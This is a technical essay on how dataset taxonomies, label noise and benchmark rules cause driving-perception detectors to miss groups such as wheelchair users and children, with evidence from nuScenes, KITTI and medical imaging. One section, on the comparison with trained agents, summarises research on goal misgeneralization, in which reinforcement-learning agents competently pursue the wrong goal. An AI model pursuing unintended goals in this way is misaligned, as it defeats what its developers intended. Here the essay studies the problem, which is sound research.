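Penquitt and colleagues also scored existing detectors against the new KITTI labels, which reversed the ranking of RT-DETR and Grounding DINO. RT-DETR, which was trained on KITTI's original labels, fell in average precision from 78.5 to 27.3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector without that training, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

RT-DETR's score on KITTI probably dropped because the model had learned which objects KITTI's annotators left out and how they drew boxes. Much of what it learned may have been KITTI's conventions rather than its annotators' mistakes, since the new labels also cover ignore regions and many boxes changed in size or position. On Cityscapes, where relabeling added only about 5% more objects, both detectors scored somewhat higher with the new labels. So the large drop on KITTI isn't a general estimate of the damage from label noise.

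### Which noise a model tolerates

If annotators label a random 20% of cyclists "pedestrian", a model trained with cross-entropy loss on enough data gives a typical cyclist an 80% probability of being a cyclist, so its most probable label is still correct. Random mistakes mostly leave the top label unchanged, as long as the right label remains the most common one and the model doesn't memorize individual examples. The CIFAR-10 result shows that such mistakes can still lower accuracy, since removing suspect labels raised it from 78% to 91%.

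If the 20% are exactly the cyclists with a foot on the ground, the noise transition matrix for the whole class is the same, but the model can detect the foot. It learns to classify these cyclists as pedestrians with near certainty, and more training data only makes it more certain. The error is harder to notice if these cyclists are a hidden subgroup, a distinct kind of object within the class for which nobody reports separate results.

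Object-dependent noise can have a similar effect without any rule. If annotators miss 70% of pedestrians who are half hidden behind parked vans, a model may learn to give such pedestrians a score of about 0.3. A detector with Autoware's default threshold of 0.35 would then discard all of them, even though annotators labeled 30%.

Label noise can affect a planner that relies on a model's probabilities even when the model's most probable labels stay correct. In the earlier example of slowing for children, the vehicle should slow for anyone with at least a 2.6% chance of being a child. If annotators randomly label 5% of adults as children, the model gives every adult about a 5% probability of being a child, and the vehicle slows for everyone. The most probable label for each adult would still be "adult", so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

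### When the guideline changes midway

Revising a guideline can make correct labels wrong even though the labels themselves haven't changed. For example, if a team moves people on scooters from "pedestrian" to "rider", their existing "pedestrian" labels follow the old guideline but violate the new one. Whether those labels count as noise depends on which version the team uses as its standard.

Such revisions are common. In *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) give the examples of Argoverse, whose second version split school buses from other buses, and Mapillary, a dataset of street images that went from 66 classes to 116. Argoverse's makers labeled new recordings, while Mapillary's makers relabeled the old images from scratch. Lin and colleagues asked which approach makes better use of a fixed budget. They measured average accuracy on wildlife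 photographs, with classes refined from 123 orders to 810 species, and average intersection over union on Mapillary.

| Strategy | Wildlife photographs | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|
| relabel the old images | 71.3 | 29.1 |
| label new images, ignore the old ones | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| label new images, also train on the old labels | 83.0 | 31.1 |
| have new labels for everything, at twice the cost | 84.5 | 31.7 |

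Labeling new images and keeping the old labels worked nearly as well as having new labels for everything. The gain on Mapillary was small, and that experiment ran only once.

When a revision splits a class, the old labels are vague but not wrong, and a developer can adjust the loss accordingly:

loss = −ln(sum of the probabilities of all new classes that the old label could mean)

Suppose an old label is "bus" and the model gives 0.3 to school bus, 0.5 to other bus and 0.2 to truck. The loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The model has to learn that the object is a bus, but the old label doesn't push it toward either type. With this loss and some automatically generated labels, accuracy on the wildlife photographs reached 84.3%.

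Mapillary's revision also merged classes. Lin and colleagues give the example of "child" and "police officer" becoming "special subject". After a merger like that, the old labels contain more information than the new ones. On Mapillary, the adjusted loss was no better than simply training on both sets of labels. *CLEO* (2024), motivated partly by changing class lists in automated driving, reports that existing methods for adding new classes have trouble when old classes change.

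A developer could handle the scooter riders by treating each old "pedestrian" label as "pedestrian or rider", but only if they know which version of the guideline each label followed. If they mix the versions, the model learns whichever is more common. Confident learning could then make the problem worse, because if 97% of scooter riders still had the old label, the method would probably flag the new, correct labels as suspect.

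Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should always label new data rather than relabel old data, but they assume that both cost the same per image, and they average their scores over many classes. Relabeling can be much cheaper when a revision affects a single rare class. In nuScenes, 503 of about 1.2 million boxes are wheelchairs. A team that changed its rule for wheelchair users could recheck those 503 boxes, but it might have to label another million objects to find as many new ones. The team could find the existing boxes only because the original annotators labeled wheelchairs separately from the more than 200,000 pedestrians.

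## When a taxonomy makes a model generalize wrongly

A detector can fail on wheelchair users even if every annotator followed the labeling instructions. This can happen through misgeneralization, in which a model fits its training labels but learns a rule that gives wrong results on new cases. Many rules fit any given set of labels, and the model may learn one that the developers did not intend.

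Generalizing wrongly is different from plain inaccuracy. Suppose one detector misses a random 5% of pedestrians, while another finds everyone except wheelchair users. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the second detector misses only 0.2% of people and scores much better. But the first detector will probably find a missed person a fraction of a second later, while the second will miss a wheelchair user in every frame. More recordings labeled with the same taxonomy would probably help the first detector but do little for the second.

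### The comparison with trained agents

Much of the research on this problem concerns agents that learn from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal, for example by avoiding every obstacle on the way to the wrong place. If an agent instead lost its skills in the new environment, that would be capability misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts an experiment with an agent that needed keys to open boxes. In the test, it competently collected many keys, even though most of them were no longer useful.

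Agents and classifiers can generalize wrongly for the same reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralization requires either a training environment that lacks diversity or something that accompanies the goal in training but not in deployment. In training, collecting keys accompanied opening boxes, much as an upright posture accompanies the label "pedestrian". *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes the resemblance to classifiers that rely on unreliable features.

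The comparison fails on goals, because a detector doesn't pursue any. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, but if a detector misses a wheelchair user, the harm depends on the planner, which may still avoid her as a solid obstacle. The agent's reward also falls when it goes wrong, whereas missing a wheelchair user doesn't lower the detector's score on a benchmark that treats wheelchair users as void.

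*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any kind of learning, but requires that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. For a detector, this could mean that its network already extracts features that identify wheelchair users as people. A developer could test this by retraining only the network's last layer on a few hundred correctly labeled wheelchair users. If that fixes the problem, the network already had the features, but the original labels didn't train the detector to use them. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the network may be too small or its training may never have required those features.

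### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn "person on foot", loosely meaning anyone who belongs on the sidewalk, including wheelchair users and children on kick scooters. The model could instead learn "upright figure without wheels".

| Object | "Person on foot", used loosely | "Upright figure without wheels" | Label in the nuScenes benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
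| adult walking | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| cyclist | no | no | bicycle |
| wheelchair user | yes | no | void |
| child on a kick scooter | yes | no | void |
| mannequin | no | yes | pedestrian |

Both rules fit the labels for walking adults and cyclists, who are far more common than the other cases. The rules give different results for wheelchair users and scooter riders, but the benchmark leaves out both groups. The mannequin is the only case here with a benchmark label that fits just one rule, and that rule is the wrong one, because the nuScenes instructions classify mannequins as adults.

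The taxonomy also makes wheels a useful cue for telling cyclists from pedestrians. Both are upright people, but nuScenes labels a bicycle and its rider together as "bicycle". A model that relies on wheels will therefore do well except on pedestrians who have them, such as wheelchair users.

A real network combines many cues, such as height, outline and context, rather than learning either of these sentences. It might give a wheelchair user a middling score, and so detect her up close but miss her at a distance. The example shows only that the labels don't rule out this failure.

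### What training does with void objects

What the model learns about wheelchair users depends on how the training procedure handles them. Suppose the detector gives each place on the road a probability p that a pedestrian is there. The loss is −ln(p) where there is a pedestrian label and −ln(1 − p) where there isn't. A model that has learned "person on foot" gives a wheelchair user a probability of 0.95, and one that has learned "upright figure without wheels" gives her 0.05.

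| Wheelchair users in training | Loss for "person on foot" | Loss for "upright figure without wheels" |
|---|---|---|
| absent from the recordings | none | none |
| present, but left out of the loss | none | none |
| treated as background | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| labeled "pedestrian" | 0.05 | 3.00 |

If wheelchair users are absent from the training data or left out of the loss, the labels fit both rules equally well, and the model will probably learn whichever is easier. If they are labeled as background, the labels fit the wrong rule better, and the model generalizes correctly from a faulty definition.

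Published code suggests that objects outside the class list are usually treated as background. MMDet3D, an open-source toolkit for training 3D detectors, gives a nuScenes box a class number only if the box's name is on the configured class list. The benchmark's list doesn't include "wheelchair". *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) gives the loss for CenterPoint, a popular lidar detector. CenterPoint predicts a map of object locations for each class, and the loss compares this map with one made from the reference boxes. Where there is no box, the correct prediction is that no object is present. A wheelchair user is therefore treated as background unless a developer excludes that location from the loss or removes its lidar points.

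Before training their own lidar detector, Caesar and colleagues deleted all lidar points inside bicycle racks, one of the void classes, because the benchmark ignores racks and the bicycles in them had no individual boxes. Otherwise, the detector would have had to treat a parked bicycle as background in a rack and as a bicycle anywhere else. They describe no such step for wheelchairs, strollers or scooters, although the same reasoning seems to apply.

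The wheelchair labels only weakly favor one rule over the other. Each of the 503 wheelchair boxes adds 2.95 to the difference in loss between the two rules, for a total of about 1,484, or less than 0.01 per box when averaged over the 220,194 pedestrian boxes. CenterPoint's loss gives less weight to easy examples, so the few hard ones count for more than this average suggests. Still, labeling all 503 as pedestrians would have favored the right rule just as weakly. Correcting the taxonomy may not be enough without more wheelchair users in the recordings.

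### When the taxonomy is to blame

Four conditions make it plausible that a taxonomy caused a model to generalize wrongly. For each, the table gives an observation that would point to another cause, such as too little data or too weak a model.

| Condition | Example | Observation that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One class holds unlike subgroups | ridden and parked bicycles are both "bicycle" | The model does no better when the subgroup has its own class |
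| A cheaper cue predicts the label | almost every labeled pedestrian is upright | Hiding the cue doesn't change the errors |
| The rules exclude the cases that would separate the cue from the intended meaning | wheelchair users are void | Adding those cases helps no more than adding as many ordinary ones |
| The mix of cases changes in use | a robotaxi service expands to a hospital district | Accuracy falls within every subgroup |

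Easily learned cues and changing streets can make a model generalize wrongly under any taxonomy. The taxonomy itself determines what is merged and what is excluded, so those are the conditions to check first.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a change in the mix of pedestrians explains a drop in a detector's overall detection rate. Suppose a detector finds 95% of people on foot and 40% of wheelchair users. Where 0.2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, it finds 94.9% of all pedestrians. Outside a hospital where 20% do, the same model finds 84%. If it also finds a smaller share of the people on foot there, something else must be different, such as the lighting or how crowded the sidewalk is.

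This condition may matter less for a robotaxi service that stays in one area. Fong and colleagues explain that nuScenes takes its training and test recordings from the same regions because its makers had such services in mind. They consider it acceptable, even desirable, for a perception model to overfit to its surroundings. That is reasonable as long as the people in the area stay the same too.

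The possible causes also tend to occur together. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that one type of abnormality made a missed finding more likely even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses. A study of children in driving data would need a similar check. Children reflect fewer lidar pulses than adults, so a fair study would compare them with adults who have equally few lidar points.

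### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Some of the clearest evidence on merged classes comes from medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied models trained on coarse labels and had a radiologist divide the test cases into finer groups. They call these groups hidden subgroups and the problem hidden stratification.

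Two of the three results below use AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| X-rays | Measure | Overall | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| hip fractures | share found | 98.1% | subtle fractures 90.0%, cervical fractures 91.1% |
| "abnormal" bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | metal hardware 0.98, degenerative disease 0.76 |
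| collapsed lungs | AUC | 0.87 | with a chest drain 0.94, without one 0.77 |

The collapsed-lung example fits the conditions best. A chest drain is a tube used to treat the collapse, so it is an easy cue for the label, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. Patients without a drain are mostly untreated and in more danger, and the model was much worse at recognizing their collapsed lungs. A hospital that used the model to find new cases would also have a different mix of patients from the test set.

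But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues didn't erase the drains from the images to see whether the model's output changed. Doctors often don't insert a drain for a small lung collapse, and small collapses are harder to see, so some of the gap could exist because the images without drains are harder to classify.

The results for bones and joints point to a different cause. Degenerative disease was the largest of the three subgroups, at 43% of the abnormal cases, so rarity can't explain why the model did poorly on it. The model was best at recognizing metal hardware, which was the rarest, at 11%. When a radiologist checked the original labels, they marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Either the annotators overlooked the rest or nobody had decided whether ordinary wear counts as abnormal, and splitting the class wouldn't fix either problem.

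The model seems to have missed hip fractures mostly because they were hard to detect. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about four of those were among the 38 subtle ones, so about a third of the misses came from 6% of the cases. Giving subtle fractures their own label would reveal their higher miss rate but wouldn't make them easier to detect.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem because a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed what they had in common. They also tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering the network's internal features and comparing clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For bones and joints, the known subgroups were about equally common in both clusters.

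Once a developer knows the subgroups, training can take them into account. A method called GroupDRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over models: maximum over groups of (average loss in the group)

This prevents a large group from outweighing a small one, but it requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that medical records often lack this information and proposes a method for finding relevant groups without it. In driving data, a merged class doesn't supply this information, so it would have to come from finer classes or attributes.

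### Rare classes in driving data

In the first nuScenes results, the lidar detector that Caesar and colleagues trained had an average precision of only 1 out of 100 for bicycles. When they counted only boxes on roads and sidewalks, it rose to 30. They suggest that bicycles elsewhere are mostly parked and partly hidden. The overall figure hides this subgroup and makes the detector look almost useless for bicycles, when it was merely poor for the ones that matter most to a car. The taxonomy may have played no part in the gap, since visibility alone could explain it.

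Peri and colleagues tested more directly whether separate classes help by retraining existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual 10, with adults, children, construction workers and police officers each in their own class. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) continued the work with better camera detectors. The table shows average precision out of 100. "Rare" means the six classes with fewer than 5,000 boxes each.

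| Detector | Adult | Child | Stroller | Average of rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lidar only | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| lidar, trained on coarse labels as well | 86.9 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| the same, filtered by a 3D camera detector | 86.6 | 5.3 | 31.6 | 9.4 |
| the same, combined with a 2D camera detector | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 29.2 |

With lidar alone, giving children their own class barely helped. By the test in the table of conditions, merging wasn't the main reason this detector couldn't recognize children. Most of the improvement came from cameras, which show details that a sparse point cloud lacks, and some came from additional training images. Those images alone raised the average for rare classes from 16.9 to 23.5.

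Ma, Peri and colleagues ran another experiment that separates finding an object from recognizing it. They kept the lidar detections but replaced the camera detector's output with the correct boxes and classes for the images. The average for rare classes jumped to 73.6, so the lidar detector must have been finding most of these objects but giving them the wrong class or too low a score. The usual mistake was to choose the most common class in the same branch of the hierarchy, such as "adult" for a child.

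Mistaking a child for an adult matters if the planner should slow for children, but not if it treats all pedestrians alike. The researchers also report a second score that ignores confusions within a branch, because they consider this mistake better than missing the child. On this measure, the best score for children rises from 32.1 to 44.7. Their judgment seems right, but it means that the hierarchy now determines which mistakes go unpenalized.

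Even the best system recognized rare road users mainly at short range. Its score for children was 37.0 within 30 meters and 1.5 beyond that. For people on small devices such as scooters, it fell from 48.9 to zero. A car that needs 21 meters to stop from 50 kilometers an hour can still stop in time if it recognizes someone within 30 meters, but with little margin. The researchers suspect that children are hard to recognize partly because a small child near the camera looks like a tall adult farther away.

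Results from later detectors confirm that rare classes need specific attention. CCF, a 2026 detector that also combines cameras and lidar, scored 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones when retrained on all 18 classes. *FOMO-3D* (2026), which was designed for rare classes and uses large pretrained vision models, scored 27.6 on the rare classes. The class list may have contributed indirectly to this weakness, since developers competing on a ten-class benchmark have little reason to design for children or strollers.

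None of these figures covers wheelchair users. Ma, Peri and colleagues evaluate 18 classes, none of which covers wheelchairs or animals, even though they criticize the standard benchmark for neglecting rare classes and say their own evaluation includes every annotated class.

### What finer classes cost

Splitting a class leaves fewer examples of each subclass. nuScenes has 2,066 boxes for children, which could come from as few as 52 children if each stayed in view for a whole scene. That isn't many for learning what children look like in every pose and at every distance.

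Finer classes can also make a model worse at the classes it already had. Ma, Peri and colleagues trained CenterPoint with 10 and with 18 classes, using two designs for its output layers. Nine classes, including car, bus and bicycle, appear in both lists. Their average precision was:

| Output layers | 10 classes | 18 classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate layers for groups of similar shape | 61.4 | 49.0 | −12.4 |
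| one set of layers shared by all classes | 62.1 | 60.3 | −1.8 |

The grouped design puts pedestrians and traffic cones in the same group because both are tall and thin. When detections within a group overlap, it keeps the one with the highest confidence. With 18 classes, cones share a group with four kinds of pedestrian. Detections of common classes tend to be kept because the model is more confident about them. In the shared design, a detection can be discarded only in favor of another of the same class.

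Most of the loss with the grouped design came from the software, but a developer who tried finer classes with that design might have concluded that the classes ruin a detector. The researchers acknowledge that their grouping for 18 classes was not the best possible, so a careful team would probably see a drop smaller than 12.4 points. The 1.8-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of finer classes. The effect was uneven: bicycles lost 5.1 points and cars lost 1.0, while barriers gained 1.6.

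Developers can recover some of this by training on both levels. In the second row of the detector table, each child also had the labels "pedestrian" and "object". Average precision over all 18 classes rose from 39.2 to 40.4, and common classes improved slightly too. The researchers discarded the coarse predictions after training, but a planner could use them as a fallback when the detector's confidence is high for "pedestrian" but low for every specific kind.

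The HUMAINT annotators had a kappa of only 0.42 for age. Better software can't fix that disagreement, and a model trained on such labels inherits their inconsistency. A team could use finer labels only for people close enough to judge, and the coarse label for everyone else.

Models that have already learned to recognize children from captioned images might need fewer labels. Results so far are mixed. When Ma, Peri and colleagues used Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, as the camera detector, rare classes scored 26.0, slightly below the 29.2 they scored with a conventional detector. The *AutoExpert* system, which used the written nuScenes definitions, also did far worse on children than on adults.

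Ma, Peri and colleagues expect that future models will learn directly from annotation guidelines, without large teams of annotators. This would make a new class much cheaper to add. It would also make the wording of the guidelines matter more, since a model that faithfully followed the nuScenes instructions would label every mannequin as an adult.

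## Why tests built on the same taxonomy miss the failure

A detector that labeled every mannequin as an adult would lose no points for it on the nuScenes benchmark, because annotators labeled the test recordings under the same instructions as the training data. A high score therefore shows that a model has learned those instructions, but not that they match what a vehicle needs to perceive.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes this kind of problem using construct validity, an idea from the social sciences. A construct is something we can't observe directly and have to infer from something we can, as when we judge how good a teacher is from pupils' exam results. A measurement has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct. Here the construct is roughly "perceives road users well enough to drive safely", and the measurement is average precision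 over ten classes.

Construct validity includes content validity, which means that the measurement covers everything that belongs to the construct. A score that leaves out wheelchair users lacks content validity if a car needs to perceive them. Construct validity also includes convergent validity, which means that the measurement agrees with other measures of the same thing. Fong and colleagues mention a finding that the nuScenes detection score correlates better with planning performance than mean average precision does. That supports the score's validity, but two measures that rely on the same labels can agree and still share the same omissions.

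### How the nuScenes code scores a wheelchair user

Wheelchair users are void in the nuScenes benchmark, which could mean two things for a detector that reports one as a pedestrian. The scoring program could ignore the detection or count it as a false alarm. The dataset's supplement doesn't say which, but Caesar and colleagues published the evaluation code, which works like this:

1. The program loads the human labels and converts each annotated class to one of the ten detection classes. It skips any box whose class has no counterpart, including every wheelchair.
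2. It removes labels and detections that are too far away, and labels that contain no lidar or radar points.
3. It removes bicycles and motorcycles that stand in bicycle racks.
4. It takes the detections in each class in order of confidence and looks for the nearest unmatched label of that class. If the two centers are close enough, the detection is correct. If not, it is a false positive.

A wheelchair user has no label left by step 4, so reporting her as a pedestrian normally counts as a false positive. But if a labeled pedestrian is close by, such as someone pushing her chair, and the detector finds only her, the program may match that detection to the other person's label and count it as correct.

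Suppose two detectors are perfect except that one ignores wheelchair users and the other reports them all as pedestrians. Using the 220,194 pedestrian boxes and 503 wheelchair boxes in *NuScenes Dataset*, and assuming that every box is within range and no companion is nearby, their results are:

| Detector | Recall and precision under the current rules | Recall and precision if wheelchair users count as pedestrians |
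|---|---|---|
| ignores wheelchair users | 100%, 100% | 99.77%, 100% |
| reports them as pedestrians | 100%, 99.77% | 100%, 100% |

The current rules score the better detector 0.23 points below the worse one. That difference is too small to influence which detector a developer chooses, so it is unlikely to have made any real system worse. But because the ranking is reversed, even a careful reader couldn't learn about the failure from the scores.

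Poor visibility doesn't justify leaving these boxes out. Dividing the data card's lidar point count for each class by the number of boxes gives about 24 points per wheelchair, compared with 10 per adult and 5 per child. A few wheelchairs close to the car could account for much of that average, but some were evidently in clear view of the lidar.

#### The bicycle-rack rule

The benchmark does exclude some objects from scoring, including bicycles parked in racks. These bicycles are not labeled individually, so correct detections of them would otherwise count as false alarms. The program therefore discards any labeled or detected bicycle or motorcycle whose center lies inside a rack's box. A pedestrian standing in the rack still counts, because the rule covers only those two classes.

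A similar rule for wheelchairs would take a few lines of code. KITTI already has one for sitting people, and does not penalize a detector for reporting them as pedestrians because the two look alike. nuScenes has a separate benchmark for classifying individual lidar points, which reduces up to 32 classes to 16, as Fong and colleagues explain. Its scoring program skips points from the excluded classes whatever the model predicts, so it ignores wheelchair users, while another nuScenes benchmark can count detecting them as a false alarm.

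An ignore rule only removes the penalty for finding her. A detector that misses her still loses nothing.

### How little a missed group costs

Children are in a different position, because the benchmark does score them, as pedestrians. The trouble is that there are few of them. If a group makes up a share s of the boxes in a class, then

overall recall = recall for everyone else − s × (recall for everyone else − recall for the group)

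Children account for 2,066 of the 220,194 pedestrian boxes, or 0.94%. A detector that found every pedestrian except the children would have a recall of 99.06%. Average precision for pedestrians would fall by about one point. Since pedestrians are one of ten classes, mean average precision would fall by about 0.1 points, and the nuScenes detection score, half of which is mean average precision, would fall by about 0.05 points.

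An ordinary scoring choice can change average precision for pedestrians about 17 times as much as missing every child does. The nuScenes benchmark averages results over four limits on how far a detection's center may be from the label's. For the lidar detector that Caesar and colleagues trained, average precision for pedestrians was 49.9 with a limit of half a meter and 66.8 with a limit of four meters.

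The averaging is deliberate, and there is a decent case for it. Fong and colleagues say that results by class and distance are available, but that the main metric and the default leaderboard omit them to reduce complexity. A single number also prevents the selective comparisons that KITTI's separate results allowed, but it hides anything that affects only one box in a hundred. The more detailed results don't show performance on children either, because "child" is not one of the ten classes.

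The tracking benchmark comes closer to what matters on the road because one of its measures is the longest period for which a tracker loses an object. This distinguishes a pedestrian who is repeatedly lost for a moment from one who is missing for several seconds. In the 2019 challenge, the average ranged from 1.4 seconds for the best entry to 5.9 for the worst. But an average can hide failures on a small group. If a tracker never found any of the children, and each child was in view for a full 20-second scene, the average for pedestrians would rise by about 0.2 seconds. Fong and colleagues also note that none of the usual tracking measures explicitly covers the highest recall a tracker can reach, which a developer needs to know when almost no misses are acceptable.

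### Objects that are too far away or too faint

Scoring rules can also exclude objects that belong to a valid class. nuScenes excludes objects beyond a distance limit that depends on their class. In d3d, a third-party toolkit for driving datasets, the limits are set to 50 meters for cars and other large vehicles, 40 for pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, and 30 for traffic cones and barriers. Under these settings, a detector gets credit for detecting a car 45 meters away but not a pedestrian at the same distance.

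Whether this limit matters depends on the car's speed. With the same reaction time and braking as in the example of the child on the sidewalk, a car traveling at 80 kilometers an hour needs about 46 meters to stop, so it would have to react to a pedestrian who was still outside the scored area. The limit is reasonable for the streets in nuScenes, where moving cars averaged only 6.6 meters per second, or 24 kilometers an hour, and a car at that speed can stop in about 6 meters. It would be a mistake to treat the same score as evidence about driving on a faster road.

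*Far3Det* (Gupta et al., 2022) makes this criticism of nuScenes and similar benchmarks and explains why the problem is hard to fix. Almost half of the objects it examined beyond 50 meters had no lidar points, which makes it difficult for annotators to place a box. Labeling at that range is still possible, since Argoverse scores detections out to 150 meters.

Tests can similarly leave out objects that the lidar misses. Waymo's *3d detection* page, which sets the rules for a challenge on its public dataset, excludes labeled boxes with no lidar points from the evaluation, much as nuScenes does. This is fair for comparing lidar detectors, because no software can find an object in a recording that contains no trace of it. But it means the test doesn't count objects the sensor fails to record. If the pulses pass above and below a chain across a driveway, the test omits the chain even though the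 car can still hit it.

Camera-only detectors have the opposite problem. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that nuScenes includes objects that lidar or radar picked up but no camera could see, so these detectors lose points for missing them. No detector loses points for missing an object that only a camera could see, so the choice of sensors determines which misses count.

### Audits that had to add labels first

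To measure how detectors perform on children or wheelchair users, a researcher needs to know which labeled people belong to those groups. Most driving datasets don't record this, so an audit usually begins with months of annotation.

The HUMAINT project, whose agreement figures came up earlier, is the largest such effort on public driving data. Fernández Llorca and colleagues added attributes such as age, sex, skin tone and means of transport to more than 90,000 people in six datasets. About 1% were children. The share of wheelchair users was:

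| Dataset | People the project aimed to label | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,000 | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 6,000 | 0% |
| CityPersons | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 42,000 | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| nuImages | 25,000 | 0.04% |

If the project met its targets exactly, that comes to about 59 wheelchair users out of 90,000 people. If a detector found 80% of them, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, so a test could expose a disastrous failure but not a moderate one. The margin is probably wider, because the annotation tool copied attributes through each nuImages sequence and some of the 59 may be the same person.

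The real number could also be higher, because annotators marked the means of transport as unknown for 5.88% of the people in EuroCity Persons. If even one in fifty of these people used a wheelchair, the dataset's count of wheelchair users would more than double.

HUMAINT added attributes to existing boxes, so its audit also misses anyone the original annotators overlooked or deliberately left out. Benchmark organizers generally keep test labels private to prevent cheating, and where they did, the project could label only training and validation images. It also excluded boxes smaller than 6,000 pixels, about 79% of the people in the six datasets, because annotators can't judge age or skin tone from a blur. The people who remain are the ones a detector is most likely to find, and, like a minimum number of lidar points, the size limit removes children at shorter distances than adults.

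Fernández Llorca and colleagues showed that the datasets contain few people from some groups, which is a reason to expect detectors to perform poorly on those groups. They did not test any detectors on their labels and describe such testing as current and future work.

Li, Chen and colleagues did run the test in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first posted in 2023 and later revised. They added about 16,000 gender labels and 20,000 age labels to people in CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, and used 3,513 existing labels for skin tone. They then ran eight pedestrian detectors on the images. In the revised version, the share of children the detectors missed was 20.14 percentage points higher than the share of adults. The first version also highlighted a gap of about 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin. The revised abstract omits that figure and emphasizes age, along with differences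 between men and women at night.

The gap for children is large, and it is equally dangerous to a child in front of a car whatever its cause. But some of it must come from children's size, so the gap alone doesn't show that the taxonomy causes it.

The same gap would barely change an overall score. If children were as rare as they are in nuScenes, a drop of 20 percentage points in recall for children would lower recall for all pedestrians by 0.19 points.

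### What other tests can reveal

#### Separate results for subgroups

Reporting results for each subgroup is the obvious remedy, and it takes little work when the information already exists. Caesar and colleagues compared results by city, weather and time of day, which required only one note per scene and no change to the class list. At night, mean average precision was 36% lower for their lidar detector and 55% and 58% lower for two camera detectors. In the rain, one of the camera detectors did slightly better than usual. The overall average showed none of these differences. They caution that the night scenes contain few objects and that annotators find it harder to label barely visible objects, so some of the drop may come from the labels.

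A researcher can do something similar for wheelchair users in nuScenes without new annotations, by changing one line of the class mapping to score them as pedestrians. The public validation recordings make up 150 of the 850 scenes with public labels, so they should contain about 90 of the 503 wheelchair boxes, possibly from as few as three wheelchairs. That is too few for a reliable detection rate, but the result would still be informative if the detector missed all of them.

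Subgroup reporting works only for groups that somebody has thought of. Developers can find others by reviewing a detector's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. In driving data, the most confident false alarms are worth reviewing, since some will be real people who are treated as void in the benchmark. But this finds only people the detector correctly detected. If it misses a wheelchair user who has no label, she appears neither among the false alarms nor among the misses, so reviewing the mistakes won't reveal her.

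#### Relabeling under a rival guideline

A developer could also have annotators relabel a sample of the test recordings under another dataset's guideline. Suppose 10% of the cyclists in the sample are waiting with a foot on the ground, and a detector trained on the one-foot rule labels them all pedestrians. The detector is right about every cyclist under its own guideline but wrong about 10% of them under the Cityscapes definitions. The drop measures how much of the score depends on that one rule, and a sample of a thousand objects would be enough to detect it.

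Like an agreement study, a second round of annotation under a different guideline doesn't determine which guideline is better. It also misses objects that both guidelines leave out. If neither team labels animals, paying for a second round still produces no animal labels.

#### Scores based on the planner

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the planning measure that Fong and colleagues say nuScenes added in 2020. A planner produces a probability for each place the vehicle might be a moment later, once with the human labels as input and once with the detector's output. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, added up over several future moments:

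divergence = sum over places of P(place | human labels) × ln[P(place | human labels) / P(place | detections)]

The advantage is that errors count according to their effect on driving. Missing a child who is stepping off the curb changes the plan a lot, so it counts heavily even if children are rare in the data, while missing a parked car on the far side of a fence hardly counts. For groups that have labels, this partly solves the problem of averages, although the final score is still an average over many moments.

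For people without labels, it can make matters worse. Say a wheelchair user is on a crosswalk, and simplify the planner's options to two, stopping and driving on. The labels omit her, so with the labels as input the planner gives driving on a probability of 0.9. A detector that misses her produces the same plan and gets a perfect 0. A detector that reports her as a pedestrian makes the planner stop, with a probability of 0.9, and the divergence is

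0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.76

Average precision would have counted her as one false alarm among hundreds of thousands of boxes, but the planning measure counts her as a serious error because she affects the vehicle's path.

Instead, one could compare the plan with what the human driver did. A driver who stopped for the wheelchair user has in effect labeled her as someone to stop for, without using a class list. But drivers also stop for reasons unrelated to the person, and sometimes fail to stop when they should.

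#### Hazards that are on no list

Some benchmarks are built around hazards instead of object classes. AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) created *COOOL*, short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", from more than 200 dashcam videos in which annotators marked objects of interest and potential hazards. The videos are meant only for testing. A model has to detect a hazard even if it has no label for it, so a system that recognizes only ten kinds of object should do badly.

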